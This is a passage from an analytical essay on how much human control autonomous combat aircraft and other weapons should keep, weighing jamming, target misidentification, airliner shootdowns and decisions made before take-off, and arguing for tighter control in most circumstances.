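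Byrnes largely accepts this. One proposal in *Nightfall* divides an engagement into five phases (searching, stalking, closure, capture and kill) and sets a level of autonomy for each. The aircraft would maintain radio silence for most of the fight and contact its operator when a moral question outweighed the tactical risk of transmitting. Another proposal would let the aircraft fire freely at unmanned aircraft but require the operator's consent to kill a person.

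The second proposal is attractive, but it depends on identifying whether a target is crewed, and such identification tends to fail. The Patriot system labelled a crewed Tornado as a missile, and the crew of the Gettysburg mistook two Super Hornets for cruise missiles. An unmanned aircraft that made the same mistake would classify a crewed aircraft as a target it was allowed to attack. The rule would be safer if it covered only objects too small to carry a person, and only when the sensors can measure size reliably.

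A broken data link is a harder problem than a slow operator. If every attack needs approval, an enemy can prevent the aircraft from attacking by jamming its link. Edwards sees resistance to jamming as a major advantage of systems that need little communication, and Byrnes points out that switching off the link may help an aircraft avoid detection.

According to *Ready, Fire, Aim*, a 2025 paper by Browne, Harp and two other US Air Force officers, senior leaders in early 2023 wanted collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) that could operate "untethered". By late 2024 the plan was to keep them under tight control, and the secretary of the Air Force said that a CCA that lost communications would return to base by default. Browne and colleagues object that this gives up the main reason for building autonomous aircraft and rewards the enemy for attacking the fighter in command, since destroying it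 could take several CCA out of the battle.

They do not want to remove human control either. In their experience, cockpit displays can show friends as enemies, enemies as friends, and aircraft that do not exist. A good pilot can recognise confusion and look for more information, whereas software under attack may report high confidence in a wrong answer. In one study they cite, subtly altered radar images made software misclassify military vehicles such as tanks up to 64 percent of the time. One of the four, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Byrnes, is apparently the captain who wrote *Nightfall*, which was far less sceptical about what such aircraft can perceive.

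Their evidence on the limits of AI dates from 2024 or earlier, and some of it is out of date. They complained that AI pilots had relied on position data from their opponents, but in April 2026 the X-62A intercepted aircraft using its own infrared sensor. That test did not address their point about deception, because the T-38 it intercepted was not trying to fool it. They may also overrate human pilots, since the pilots who shot down the Black Hawks had first flown past to look at them.

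One compromise between disarming the aircraft and letting it choose and attack targets on its own is to let it finish an attack after losing the link, if an operator approved that particular target while the link still worked. The aircraft would have to track the target without a break and attack before a time limit ran out. A jammer could still prevent new attacks.

### Whether air combat deserves its own rule

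Amoroso and Tamburrini think it is a mistake to look for one standard of control for every weapon. They would make Sharkey's two highest levels, in slightly modified form, the default. States could then agree on exceptions, depending on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it behaves:

- Approving the machine's choice may be enough for targets that people identified while planning. It may also be enough for targets that turn up later in a structured setting, if a person confirms that no civilians are there.
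- A veto may be enough for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, such as the Phalanx gun on warships.
- Loitering, learning from data and operating in swarms make a weapon less predictable, and so always count towards more control.
- Full autonomy after activation is never acceptable.

This is more realistic than Sharkey's single standard, since it permits defences against missiles that arrive too fast for approval. But the considerations can conflict, as they do for a CCA escorting a crewed fighter. The CCA defends a vehicle with a person inside, which favours giving the operator only a veto, but it may also loiter, rely on machine learning and fly in a group, all of which favour closer control. Amoroso and Tamburrini leave such conflicts to negotiators, who have struggled to agree on much simpler matters.

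Air-to-air combat is an obvious candidate for an exception, since an enemy fighter over the open sea has no civilian buildings near it. Edwards argues that even a weapon that cannot recognise civilians may be lawful where there are none, and quotes the examples of tanks in a remote desert and warships far from shipping routes. Airliners are also easier to recognise than most civilians on the ground because they file flight plans and carry transponders. Horowitz and Scharre note that fighter pilots already depend on sensors and may have only seconds to decide. A machine would therefore replace less human judgement in air combat than in a careful ground attack.

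The shooting down of misidentified airliners weakens this case considerably. Civilians are rarer in the sky than in a town, but they travel in large groups. All 764 people aboard Iran Air 655, Malaysia Airlines 17 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 were killed.

An air-to-air weapon can make fewer mistakes than a weapon used against ground targets and still kill more civilians, because a single mistake can destroy an airliner. In an invented example, a ground-attack weapon hits the wrong object once in 50 attacks and kills five civilians each time, an average of 0.1 civilian deaths per attack. If an air-to-air weapon makes a mistake only once in 1,000 attacks, but each mistake kills 200 civilians aboard an airliner, the average is 0.2 deaths per attack, twice as high even though mistakes are 20 times less likely.

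People took part in the decisions that destroyed those airliners, so the cases do not show that human approval would prevent the next such loss. However, civil aircraft clearly do fly close to fighting, and identification can fail despite transponders and published routes. The presence of civilians is therefore a better basis for an exception than the target being in the air, since the sky near an airport may be more dangerous for civilians than empty desert.

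The argument from short decision times also has a limit. Edwards argues that a frightened soldier may shoot first when in doubt, but a robot can wait, even if it is destroyed as a result. An unmanned fighter can do the same if it has no crewed aircraft to protect.

The best argument for a looser rule therefore applies only in narrow circumstances. If the authorities have closed the airspace and confirmed that it is empty of civil traffic, and a missile is heading for a crewed fighter, it is reasonable to let the CCA respond unless the pilot vetoes it. An order to hunt enemy fighters beside a working airline route meets few of these conditions, even though it is also air-to-air combat.

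### Deciding before take-off

Many defenders of autonomy argue that people still decide, but earlier. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the human factors researcher Schraagen draws on the economist Herbert Simon's idea that human rationality always operates within limits, and thinks the same is true of autonomy in weapons. People choose the mission and its constraints, which Schraagen calls mission autonomy, and the aircraft selects and attacks targets within them, which is platform autonomy. On this account, looking only at the last step is like blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by how the hospital works.

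Schraagen is right that people exercise much of their control over an attack while planning it. Planning can involve hundreds of people for months, and the final approval may add little to their work. But Schraagen also concludes that a guided missile aimed at one target does not differ in kind from a loitering munition that searches for a class of targets, because people program the limits of both.

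People can be much more aware of what an attack will hit when they choose a particular target than when they choose only a type of target. Somebody who aims at a particular launcher can have evidence about it and what is near it, but somebody who programs an aircraft to attack "launchers" has no such evidence about the ones it has yet to find. Setting limits on an attack gives people control only if they can foresee what will fall within those limits. A landmine also operates within limits that people set, but the person who buried it does not know who will step on it.

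Amoroso and Tamburrini make a related criticism of a Dutch proposal for humans to exercise control when planning an attack. They argue that this helps little with targets that appear unexpectedly and is deeply problematic where civilians are present.

How long a decision made before take-off remains informed depends on how quickly the facts behind it change. If a fact changes at random after an average time *T*, the probability that it has stayed true for a time *t* is:

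P = e^(−t/T)

The average times in this table are invented:

| Fact at take-off | Average time before it changes | Still true after 30 minutes | Still true after 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hangar is at these coordinates | 10 years | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| The launcher is at these coordinates | 6 hours | 92% | 51% |
| No airliner has entered the area | 4 hours | 88% | 37% |
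| The road beside the target is empty | 10 minutes | 5% | Almost certainly not |

A commander's decision to attack remains informed only until one of the facts it depends on changes. The commander can approve an attack on an isolated hangar hours ahead, but not one on a launcher on a public road, where traffic may arrive at any time. Approval can come earlier if the aircraft rechecks the facts before it fires, but it can recheck only what its sensors can detect. They might show that a lorry has arrived on the road, but not that friendly troops captured the launcher an hour ago.

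Air forces already accept some delay between decision and impact. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, argues that a person should remain the ultimate decision-maker, and gives the example of two F-35A pilots who lose most of their communications on the way to attack a hardened facility. They judge their fuel, the threats and the risk to bystanders from what they can see in the cockpit, and decide to continue. They then release long-range cruise missiles, which refine their own approach and aim point.

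Visser's scenario is a good answer to the claim that jamming makes human decisions impossible, because the people deciding are nearby and need no link to headquarters. But the scenario is invented, so it is not evidence that pilots would decide well. The answer also does not apply to a CCA that has lost contact with its pilot.

The pilots also decide well before impact. A missile flying 500 kilometres at 250 metres a second takes about 33 minutes to arrive, and in the scenario nobody checks the target again during that time. This is tolerable if bystanders are unlikely to enter the area, because a hardened facility does not move.

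By the same calculation, a commander who wants to be 90 percent sure that the road beside the launcher is still empty needs information no more than about a minute old. Somebody could therefore hardly make the decision before take-off, and would have to make a new one for almost every attack.
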